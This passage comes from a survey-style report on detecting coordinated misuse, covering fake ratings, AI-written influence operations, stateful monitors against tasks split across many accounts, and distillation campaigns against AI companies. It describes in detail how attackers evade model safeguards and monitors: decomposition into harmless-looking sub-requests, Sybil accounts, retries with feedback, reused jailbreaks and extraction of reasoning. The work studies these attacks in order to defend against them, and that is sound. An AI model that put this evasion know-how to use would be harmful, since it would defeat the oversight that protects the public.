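*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes another approach, which starts with what a campaign is trying to change. The method checks whether a product's ratings look distorted before looking at who posted them.

For each product and period, the program compares the spread of star ratings with the usual spread. It uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which multiplies the share of ratings that would have to move by the number of stars they would move. If a tenth of the ratings had shifted from three stars to five, the distance would be 0.2. A small sample of ratings will differ somewhat from the usual spread by chance, so the program subtracts the distance that chance would produce on average. Call the result d, which can be positive or negative. An account's score is then

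S = Σ a × d

where a is the number of ratings that the account posted in each period, and the sum covers all products and periods. Chance differences tend to cancel out for honest reviewers, however active they are. An account that repeatedly takes part in manipulation accumulates a high score.

Guo and colleagues tested the method by planting manipulated ratings in historical Amazon data. They divided the same manipulation among different numbers of accounts. When the accounts weren't reused, the AUC was 0.500, no better than chance. It rose to 0.797 as reuse increased. In a test with a mixture of manipulation methods, combining the method's scores with a detector for accounts that repeatedly act together raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874.

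AI-written text doesn't protect a campaign from this method, because the program never reads the reviews. To succeed, the operator has to move the ratings. But the method can't identify the members of a campaign that uses each account only once, and Guo and colleagues exclude such campaigns from its scope. A distorted rating can also have an innocent cause.

Applying the idea to politics would be harder because political discussion has no stable normal level. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels in the TeleTwin data posted about ten times as many messages on the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer. A detector that only looked for unusual totals would probably have raised an alarm.

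### What AI-written campaigns have achieved

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic disrupted the operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and it rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Six.

| Operation | Reported scale or outlet | Breakout category |
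|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Daily output for a local radio station | Four |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Paid promotion on over 100 Iranian channels | Three |
| Fake news favouring the Awami League in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | About 300 social media accounts | Three |
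| Commercial network traced to a French advertising agency | About 70 news sites and over 300 X accounts | Two |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts | Two |
| Campaign aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | The group's own media and amplifier accounts | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Russian state-media news desks | Existing broadcasters and news channels | Not rated |

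AI made writing much easier for these operators, but most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, yet Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The material reached its widest genuine audience where state media distributed it.

These ratings are only a rough guide to what AI-written campaigns could achieve. Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience, and the scale measures how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. Some figures are also unreliable. The Malaysian platform's own records showed its fake accounts generating millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those numbers.

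The operations were also more repetitive than Schroeder and colleagues' forecast would suggest. The French network's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other in September 2025, and most of its commenting accounts were created within the same two months. The operator of the UAE-linked campaign gave Claude the same mission statement in hundreds of sessions.

Some of the repetition had moved from the posts to the instructions used to generate them, which an AI company can see but a social media platform can't. Judo had to work out a spammer's template from the finished messages, whereas Anthropic could sometimes read the template itself. Anthropic could also see operations while people were still planning them.

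Some influence campaigns still rely on plain copying. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that published 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026, an average of about 670 per account. Because the study looked for identical or nearly identical text, it can't show how many other campaigns had stopped repeating themselves, but it does show that simple detectors can still find many coordinated posts.

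### Genuine movements also look coordinated

Coordination alone is hardly a reason to ban anyone, because people who care about a cause often share the same links and slogans at the same time, many of them through organised campaigns. The largest coordinated cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 American elections had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through an app that called for stricter gun control. A smaller cluster promoted a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare organisation.

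Such cases may be the majority in some debates. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found 11 coordinated groups, most of which did advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian work. A few of them made most of the misleading or disputed claims. The study recommends suspending accounts or reducing their visibility only where coordination and such claims occur together. This would protect many genuine movements, but the platform would again have to judge whether claims are true, a judgment Schroeder and colleagues hoped to avoid.

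Vargas and colleagues measured how well a classifier could distinguish influence campaigns from other groups of Twitter users. They used over 160 million tweets from ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. For comparison, they collected tweets from members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, academics who study security, and a random group of users. The classifier examined daily patterns such as who retweeted whom. They reported its performance as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of campaigns it caught with the share of flagged groups that really were campaigns.

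The classifier scored 0.98 when it had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, but 0.71 on campaigns and communities that were new to it, mainly because it wrongly flagged legitimate activity more often. Campaigns differed and changed their tactics over time, so what the classifier learned from one didn't always apply to the next.

A detector with an F1 score of 0.71 could be much less useful in practice if campaigns are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate communities. If one group in ten is a campaign, its F1 score is about 0.71, and 64% of the groups it flags are campaigns. If only one group in 1,000 is a campaign, fewer than 2% of the flagged groups are campaigns. Vargas and colleagues intended their classifier to provide evidence for human analysts, and thought it needed further work before large-scale use.

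False positives can also fall unevenly across political groups. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign that Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted, the detector that compared meanings would have flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. It would have flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war. Channels that relayed the same sources were most at risk, so a platform could unintentionally penalise one side of a conflict more heavily.

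A successful campaign makes ordinary channels harder to distinguish from coordinated ones. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated a planted claim after seeing it, and the detector wrongly flagged several of them. To separate them from the campaign, a platform would need other evidence, such as which channels made the claim first.

### Campaigns that nobody has found

Somebody had already detected every real campaign in these studies. For example, the 0.98 that Vargas and colleagues report applies to campaigns that Twitter had caught. A classifier trained on those campaigns will probably be best at finding similar ones, and its measured catch rate is weak evidence of how well it would catch campaigns that Twitter never noticed.

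Planted campaigns avoid this problem because the researchers know which channels are part of each campaign. But researchers can plant only the kinds of campaign they think of. The TeleTwin campaigns used new channels with two weeks of history, while real operators may spend months making an account credible.

The evidence that the operations Anthropic found had low reach has the same limitation. A campaign that attracted a large audience without being noticed wouldn't appear in the company's report, and neither would one that never used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that such activity is rarely limited to one platform, so even a company that finds a campaign may see only part of it.

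Outside tips give some idea of what a company misses. At least two of Anthropic's nine cases began with a tip. An investigative project called All Eyes on Wagner helped expose the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI reported the Kenyan one after noticing that someone had returned to its own service. The number of other operations that were running at the time and went unreported is unknown.

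## Experiments with safeguards that look across requests and accounts

Detectors of influence campaigns compare accounts because a single post often looks harmless. AI companies have the same problem when someone splits a forbidden task into several requests to a model. A *stateless* safeguard judges each request alone, while a *stateful defence* judges it together with earlier requests. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much considering earlier requests helps, and a 2026 proof establishes a limit on how much it can help.

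### Why perfect classification isn't enough

Suppose a harmful program needs four ordinary pieces of code, and honest programmers ask an AI model for each piece 1,000 times a day. An attacker asks for the four pieces separately and assembles them on another computer. If the safeguard allows all four requests, the attack succeeds. If it always refuses one of the pieces, it stops the attack but also refuses 1,000 honest requests a day. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because each request is permissible.

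A stateful defence could record what each user has received and refuse the piece that would complete a harmful set. This works if each record covers exactly those requests whose answers reach the same person or group. When the defence splits an attacker's requests across four user records, each record looks harmless. The defence may also refuse an honest request if it combines four strangers' requests into one record.

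The approach began with image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that cancels accounts that submit long runs of nearly identical images, a sign that someone is searching for one the classifier will get wrong. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), attackers who adapted to four such defences succeeded almost 100% of the time. Designers of these defences also have to choose how much similarity to treat as suspicious. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false positives, and derives upper limits on what the defences can detect.

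### Keeping a history for each user

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests stateful defences on language models. Many existing test questions were unsuitable because they were so easy that an attacker's own weak model could answer them, or so mild that strong models didn't refuse them.

The researchers started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question only if several strong models without safety training agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to give it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers also made 15 questions on cybersecurity.

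On the biology questions, a weak model working alone did little better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 refused more than 90% of them when asked directly. But the weak model answered 69% correctly when it could ask o3 harmless-looking sub-questions.

The researchers' defence keeps a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads it with the list and decides whether the user is trying to do something harmful. If so, the defence refuses that user's later requests. The list holds the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent because a model can read only a limited amount at once, and a user's latest prompts may all be innocent.

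With Llama-3-70B as the reviewing model, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model trained for the purpose improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The defence still raised many false alarms. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the defence was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% of its flags were correct. Judging prompts one at a time was far worse, with 1.5% of flags correct. The defence's performance held up well as harmful prompts became rarer, but more than four-fifths of its flags were wrong at every ratio tested. A company could use such flags to choose accounts for closer review, but they would hardly justify a ban on their own.

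False alarm rates might be lower in real use, because the harmless prompts in this test came from the original WMDP questions and so covered nearly the same subjects as the harmful ones. Most real users ask about other subjects. But harmful users are also rare in practice, which would lower the share of flags that are correct.

The defence doesn't compare accounts, so an attacker who opens a second account starts with an empty list. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that opening accounts takes money and effort, and that switching between them may itself look unusual.

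### Grouping requests from different accounts

A year later, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for attackers who use many accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). They tested it on exercises from security competitions, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. In their simulated attacks, a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

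The new monitor first uses an ordinary monitor to give each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second program turns the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The new monitor compares this embedding with the average embedding of each cluster of earlier requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster, whichever accounts they came from.

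A language model reviews the new request only if the request is rather suspicious on its own or its cluster already contains several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions. The model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, then allows or refuses it.

The clusters make this fast enough for live use. If a service had sorted a million transcripts into 1,000 clusters, each new request would need 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. In the experiment, about 99% of requests had negligible extra delay.

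| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. However, the improvement is modest, and the monitor still interrupts many honest conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it interrupted about 400 of the 27,200 honest conversations in one test stream. Real services probably have far more than 100 honest conversations for each attacking one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic grew.

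Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They could see its suspicion scores and how it had clustered their requests. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous old requests stayed in the clusters and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consult several related clusters at once and to remove duplicate evidence. They still expect that an attacker who works very hard to conceal what they are doing can complete part of a task.

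### Learning a family of attacks from a few examples

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The attackers had reused variants of their jailbreaks under different user names, so the reviewing model could compare several versions. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A swarm benefits from sharing jailbreaks that work, but each reuse also gives the defender another example.

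Peng and colleagues (2024) had already used such examples in *Rapid Response*. Their method has a language model write many imitations of an observed jailbreak, then trains a filter on them. After the filter had learned from one example of each strategy, further attacks using the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that differed more from the examples succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

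Later results suggest that learning from examples works less well against splitting. In the 2025 experiment, Brown and colleagues trained the safety filter Llama Guard on a fifth of their test prompts. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreaks, but only from 0.60 to 0.76 for the parts of split questions. One would expect this if jailbreaks share oddities that honest requests lack, while the parts of a split task look like honest requests. Someone also has to notice the first example before a filter can learn from it.

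### Two worlds that look the same

Clustering relies on the attacker's requests having something in common. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do when it sees nothing that connects the attacker's accounts.

Imagine that three accounts send requests A, B and C. The accounts could all belong to one attacker, who combines the answers elsewhere, or to three strangers who never share their answers. The wording, accounts, order and timing of the requests are identical in both cases.

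The service has the same information about the first request in both worlds, so under any rule it makes the same decision. The history is therefore still identical when the second request arrives, so the second decision is also the same, and so is the third. (This holds for a rule that involves chance if the random draws are the same in both worlds.) If the service allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in one world and nothing bad happens in the other.

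A better reviewing model can't solve this problem, because anything the service calculates from the requests, including summaries, risk scores and the model's own draft answers, will also be the same in both worlds. The service could tell them apart only with information from another source.

The service can still stop the attack by refusing request A in both worlds, but it then refuses an honest stranger in one of them. Sun and colleagues calculated the lowest possible cost of such protection. They assumed that the attacker gets one attempt at each request, and that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same function. To stop a task, the service has to refuse at least one of the functions it needs, and the cheapest choice is the one that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests that the service would refuse if it did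 this for every task, and B the number it is willing to refuse. For B up to D, the lowest achievable rate of attack success, measured on the least protected task, is

1 − B / D

In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 of 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. A service that refused at most 1% of honest requests, about 114, would still let attackers succeed at least 94% of the time.

### When a defence can work

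The service can stop attacks while refusing far fewer honest requests if honest users come in lasting groups that it recognises. If the people who need a sensitive function mostly use established accounts, and the attacker's requests come from unfamiliar ones, the service can refuse that function to newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues studied, this stopped every attack while refusing only 0.8% of honest requests. When every honest user also arrived as a newcomer, stopping every attack meant refusing the full 17.5%.

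Most arrangements lie between these extremes. The researchers generated hundreds of random arrangements and allowed the service to refuse 1% of honest requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine-tenths of the arrangements had rates between 36% and 91%.

Even the favourable arrangement gives much less protection if attackers can retry. If both attackers and honest users make up to R attempts, the lowest achievable attack success is

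1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

or zero if this is negative. Here β is the share of honest requests that the service refuses, and d is the share of honest users it would have to turn away to stop every task. With β at 1% and d at 0.8%, the service can stop every attack if R is 1. Attack success rises to about 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. To keep an attacker out, the service has to refuse every attempt, and because it can't tell the two apart, it also refuses some honest users up to sixteen times each.

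This result depends on counting every refusal. If the company instead counts honest users who never get an answer, and f is their share, the limit becomes 1 − f / d and does not depend on the number of attempts.

Under either way of counting, feedback helps an attacker, who can see which requests pass and concentrate on those most likely to succeed. The chance of getting every piece then approaches 100% as R grows, by the repeated-attempt formula. The service can prevent this only by refusing every version of at least one needed piece, which also means refusing honest users who want that piece.

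The service learns less than the attacker, because it can't tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. Across 3,072 simulated settings, the median success rate was 99.4% for an attacker that used a standard learning algorithm and knew only whether each request had passed, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never adapted.

So the proof doesn't rule out every stateful defence. Protection is possible with little burden on honest users when those users come in lasting, recognisable groups, the attacker's requests come from outside those groups, and attempts are limited. Unlimited retries with feedback remove this protection if the service's rules stay the same and some version of every request the attacker needs has a chance of passing.

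### Ten policies and two caps

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They started with 491 tasks and kept 262. For each of these, two commercial models refused the whole task, the attacker's own model failed at it alone, the protected service answered every part when it came separately, and the assembled answers passed automatic tests.

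The researchers then generated honest requests for the same functions and checked that the answers provided those functions. For 91 tasks, every function had at least ten such requests. Together, these tasks used 365 functions and had 11,393 honest requests. The researchers also added 1.5 million ordinary requests from public collections to represent unrelated traffic.

A policy was acceptable only if it refused at most 1% of the honest requests for the same functions and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt at each request. All ten policies met the 0.5% cap here, so the table reports refusal rates only for honest requests for the same functions.

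| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Honest requests refused | Attack success, new kinds of task | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, which looks up similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
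| Clusters of similar requests, with a reviewing model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary, with a reviewing model | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Descriptions of forbidden tasks, with a reviewing model | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Record of functions, with a reviewing model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of every function released | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

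No policy both stopped the attacks and stayed within the caps. The running summary stopped nearly all attacks on new kinds of task, but only by refusing almost two-thirds of the honest requests.

The test was unfair to some of the practical policies. Four of them used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the honest requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so the model almost never reached what the user wanted. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. The researchers fixed this, but TwinGate still had no useful setting within the caps. The clustering policy was an adaptation of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, and its failure shows little about how the original would do with a more capable reviewing model.

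The results with the exact record are better evidence. The researchers gave this policy the exact function each request would provide, which no real service could determine so reliably, and it still had to refuse 22% of the honest requests to stop every attack. Some of those refusals were needed only because the policy had to decide before later requests arrived. With the whole sequence available in advance, the minimum would have been 17%. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests, but attackers who used a new account for each request always succeeded.

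The results also depended on how many honest users wanted the same functions. On new kinds of task, with about 12 honest requests for each attacking one, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With one honest request for each attacking one, the best policy within the caps limited the success rate of attacks to 40% on the first attempt, but this rose to 84% by the fifth.

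A company might reasonably exceed the 1% cap for a function that few people need. In one simulation, honest requests for the sensitive functions made up 0.061% of honest traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect about one honest request in 6,400. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic makes a defence look less harmful than it is, since the people who need those functions still lose a quarter of their requests. The company could reduce that harm by checking those users and giving them separate access, much as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos.

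### Identity, cost and control over answers

Since defenders can't tell from the requests alone who combines the answers, they have to get that information elsewhere or limit what attackers can do. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, imposing costs on new identities and retries, and controlling how people use the answers.

The identity problem is older than language models. In a *Sybil attack*, one party pretends to be many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied computer networks that rely on several members at once to guard against faulty or hostile ones. This precaution fails if one party secretly controls all the members relied on. He showed that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification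 of identities as the only approach that could eliminate the attacks completely, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity.

An AI company is in a better position than those networks because it already decides who gets an account. It could ask for identity documents or a payment method and refuse the same person a second account. However, ten people with genuine documents could still pool their answers, and one person could still combine answers from accounts at several companies.

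Making new accounts expensive limits retries even when the service can't tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Suppose a task needs four pieces, each request has a 10% chance of passing, and every attempt needs a new account. The attacker would need 40 accounts on average, which would cost $40 at $1 per account and $2,000 at $50. The higher price might deter a petty fraudster but not a government, and it would also keep out honest people who can't afford it or don't want to identify themselves.

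A company can control a model's answers more easily when the model acts as an agent than when it writes text. The company can limit which tools the agent uses, or run its code in an isolated environment and watch what the code does. If the pieces are combined inside that environment, the company can see it happen, but it can't see what a user does with the text of an answer after copying it to another computer.

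### How far the tests resemble real traffic

The two experiments from 2026 reach different conclusions partly because they used different honest requests. Brown and colleagues took theirs from collections of coding and web-browsing conversations, while the attacks were security exercises. Probably few of the honest users needed the same steps as the attackers, so the monitor could partly tell the two groups apart by subject alone. Sun and colleagues gave every attacking request at least ten honest counterparts and rotated which one counted as the attacker's, so that no clue in the wording could help.

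Real traffic is probably somewhere between these extremes, since security professionals ask for some of the same things as attackers, but not all. Sun and colleagues note that public data don't show who shares answers outside a service or which accounts belong together, so outside researchers can't easily tell which experiment is closer to reality. AI companies could partly settle this by counting how many users request each sensitive function and how many of those users have established accounts.

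Real attackers may also be less careful than the proof assumes, since it applies to attackers who leave no trace such as repeated text. People in the two-month exercise reused their jailbreaks even though they could watch the monitor group them, and the operator of the UAE-linked influence campaign repeated one mission statement in hundreds of sessions.

The tasks in Sun and colleagues' experiment were also short, averaging four functions each. A campaign that needs thousands of requests gives the service many more chances to find a shared payment card, a repeated instruction or some other sign that the accounts belong together.

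## Misuse of AI services through many accounts

AI companies have uncovered campaigns of thousands or millions of requests. The largest were attempts at *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor secretly collects their models' outputs to build a rival model.

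Distillation is probably the closest match to spam among the known misuses of AI models. Distillers, like spammers, gain a little from each success and need many of them, which gives the defender plenty of examples to study. They also work through accounts they can replace. But unlike a spam message, almost any one of a distiller's requests might have come from an honest customer. The harm comes from collecting the answers, so distillation is also a form of splitting.

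### About 670 exchanges per account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers), an average of about 670 per account. An account that spread 670 exchanges over two months would make about 11 a day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses Claude at work.

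The number of exchanges per account varied widely between developers. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which used "hundreds" of accounts. If it used 500, each made about 6,800 exchanges on average, compared with about 560 for the other two developers' accounts. A limit on exchanges per account might have caught many of Moonshot's accounts, but a limit low enough to catch the other two developers' accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

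Judging the requests one at a time wouldn't have helped much either. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking prompt that asks for careful data analysis. The company became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Judo recognised a botnet's spam by similar repetition.

### Shared payments, timing and metadata

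DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic suspected that the operators were dividing the work among the accounts, partly to avoid detection. If so, this tactic also produced patterns that helped to connect the accounts.

Anthropic also used metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot had used a mixture of account types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. The timing of MiniMax's activity also fitted the company's published product plans.

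Changing the wording doesn't remove these traces, just as it doesn't change a sender's reputation in email. But the traces exist only if the operator reuses something, and the proof about unlinkable accounts covers an operator who reuses nothing. As with influence campaigns, Anthropic's evidence leaves out any accounts it failed to link.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch suggests central direction, but it would have been weak evidence by itself because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Such a fast switch also means that a new model's defences have to work from the day of release. The defender can still use what it already knows about the accounts, even if the new model attracts different requests.

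### Bans and replacements

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which relay customers' requests through accounts the services control. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. New accounts replaced banned ones, within hours according to Just Security.

The network also mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the suspicious activity harder to see. This also made banning the whole network more harmful, because some of those customers were probably using Claude for ordinary work, even if the service they bought it from had broken Anthropic's rules.

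Anthropic and OpenAI both now ban accounts in large numbers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began their attacks. OpenAI described its own methods in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that OpenAI was banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week, and removing whole networks together.

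A large number of bans could mean that the company has become better at finding accounts or that distillers are opening more of them. The time an account survives is more informative. By Little's law, a network of 20,000 accounts that each last 30 days needs about 670 new accounts a day. If the average lifetime fell to two hours, 670 new accounts a day would sustain a network of only about 56, and the operator would need 240,000 a day to keep 20,000 running. Anthropic achieved two hours only for some accounts, though, so the average may be much longer.

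### A campaign with four prompts per user

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the protected reasoning of its models. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July. On those two days OpenAI observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

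No practical limit on prompts per user would have prevented this. But few honest customers send prompts for this purpose, so OpenAI could search for similar prompts across accounts. An operator who collects ordinary answers about programming, as MiniMax reportedly did, is harder to distinguish from an honest customer.

OpenAI also fixed the software flaw behind the campaign. Such a fix blocks every variant that needs the flaw, whichever account sends it, and the company doesn't have to link the accounts to each other. This option isn't available when distillers only want the ordinary answers that the service sells.

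The 15,000 users may not all have belonged to one group. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. Some of the others could have been independent users copying a method that had begun to circulate.

### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence early. The range is also wide, since a 90% reduction lets through ten times as much data as a 99% reduction.

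Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version of the claim, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This measure covers only Claude's reasoning, so a distiller could lose nearly all of it and still collect the final answers and any summaries of the reasoning.

Those summaries are still quite useful for training a copy. In a comparison by Anthropic that 许 describes, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, 8.6 percentage points lower. The share of the benefit lost by hiding the full reasoning depends on what the model would have scored without any data from Claude.

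O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where models trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the copier trains the model further.

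Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured reduction can differ from the true one. Suppose distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens a day before the new defences, of which Anthropic recognised 80 million. If they now take 30 million and Anthropic recognises 4 million, the measured reduction is 95% but the true one is 70%. If detection improved instead, Anthropic would be counting a larger share of the remaining extraction, and the true reduction would be greater than the measured one.

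Distillers may also have moved to other models. 许 reports that Anthropic warned that distillers will switch to less protected models unless other companies build similar defences. Distillation could therefore fall at Anthropic while rising at another company.

Even with these doubts, a reduction of this size would matter because the harm grows with the amount of data. A 90 to 99% cut to MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would leave between 130,000 and 1.3 million. The lower number is close to the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign, which Anthropic put at over 150,000 exchanges. That many exchanges would still be worth collecting for some purposes, but a developer that wanted millions would have to spend much more to get them.

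### Making each attempt more expensive

Part of Anthropic's defence is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

Charging for failed attempts makes retries more expensive. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks meant to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about two attempts per success against the older model and 500 against the newer one. If OpenAI charged the same for every attempt, each success would cost 270 times as much against the newer model.

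A swarm that shared an unusually successful method would pay much less. The 0.2% figure also comes from OpenAI's own attackers, which were six AI models according to 新智元. Outsiders may find methods that these models didn't.

Some honest customers are charged for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches 95% of these attempts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Slightly more than half of the blocked requests would then be honest. Charging for a blocked request is a more reasonable response to a single flag than a ban, because an honest customer would lose only the price of the request rather than an account.

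### An espionage campaign divided among agents

Some operators want to use a model for a harmful task, not copy it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group broke into a few of its targets.

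The operators split the operation among sub-agents, which are agents that each handle part of a larger job. Each sub-agent received a task that looked like legitimate technical work, with little information about the wider purpose.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Many of the individual tasks had looked acceptable, but the number of requests and, by Anthropic's account, their persistence eventually exposed the campaign.

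This supports the case for reviewing activity over time, but the review came too late for some victims. A company that detects a distillation campaign halfway through can still deny the distiller half the data, but a ban does very little for an organisation whose secrets have already been copied. Monitors for this kind of misuse therefore need to connect the tasks early in the operation.

### The market for resold access

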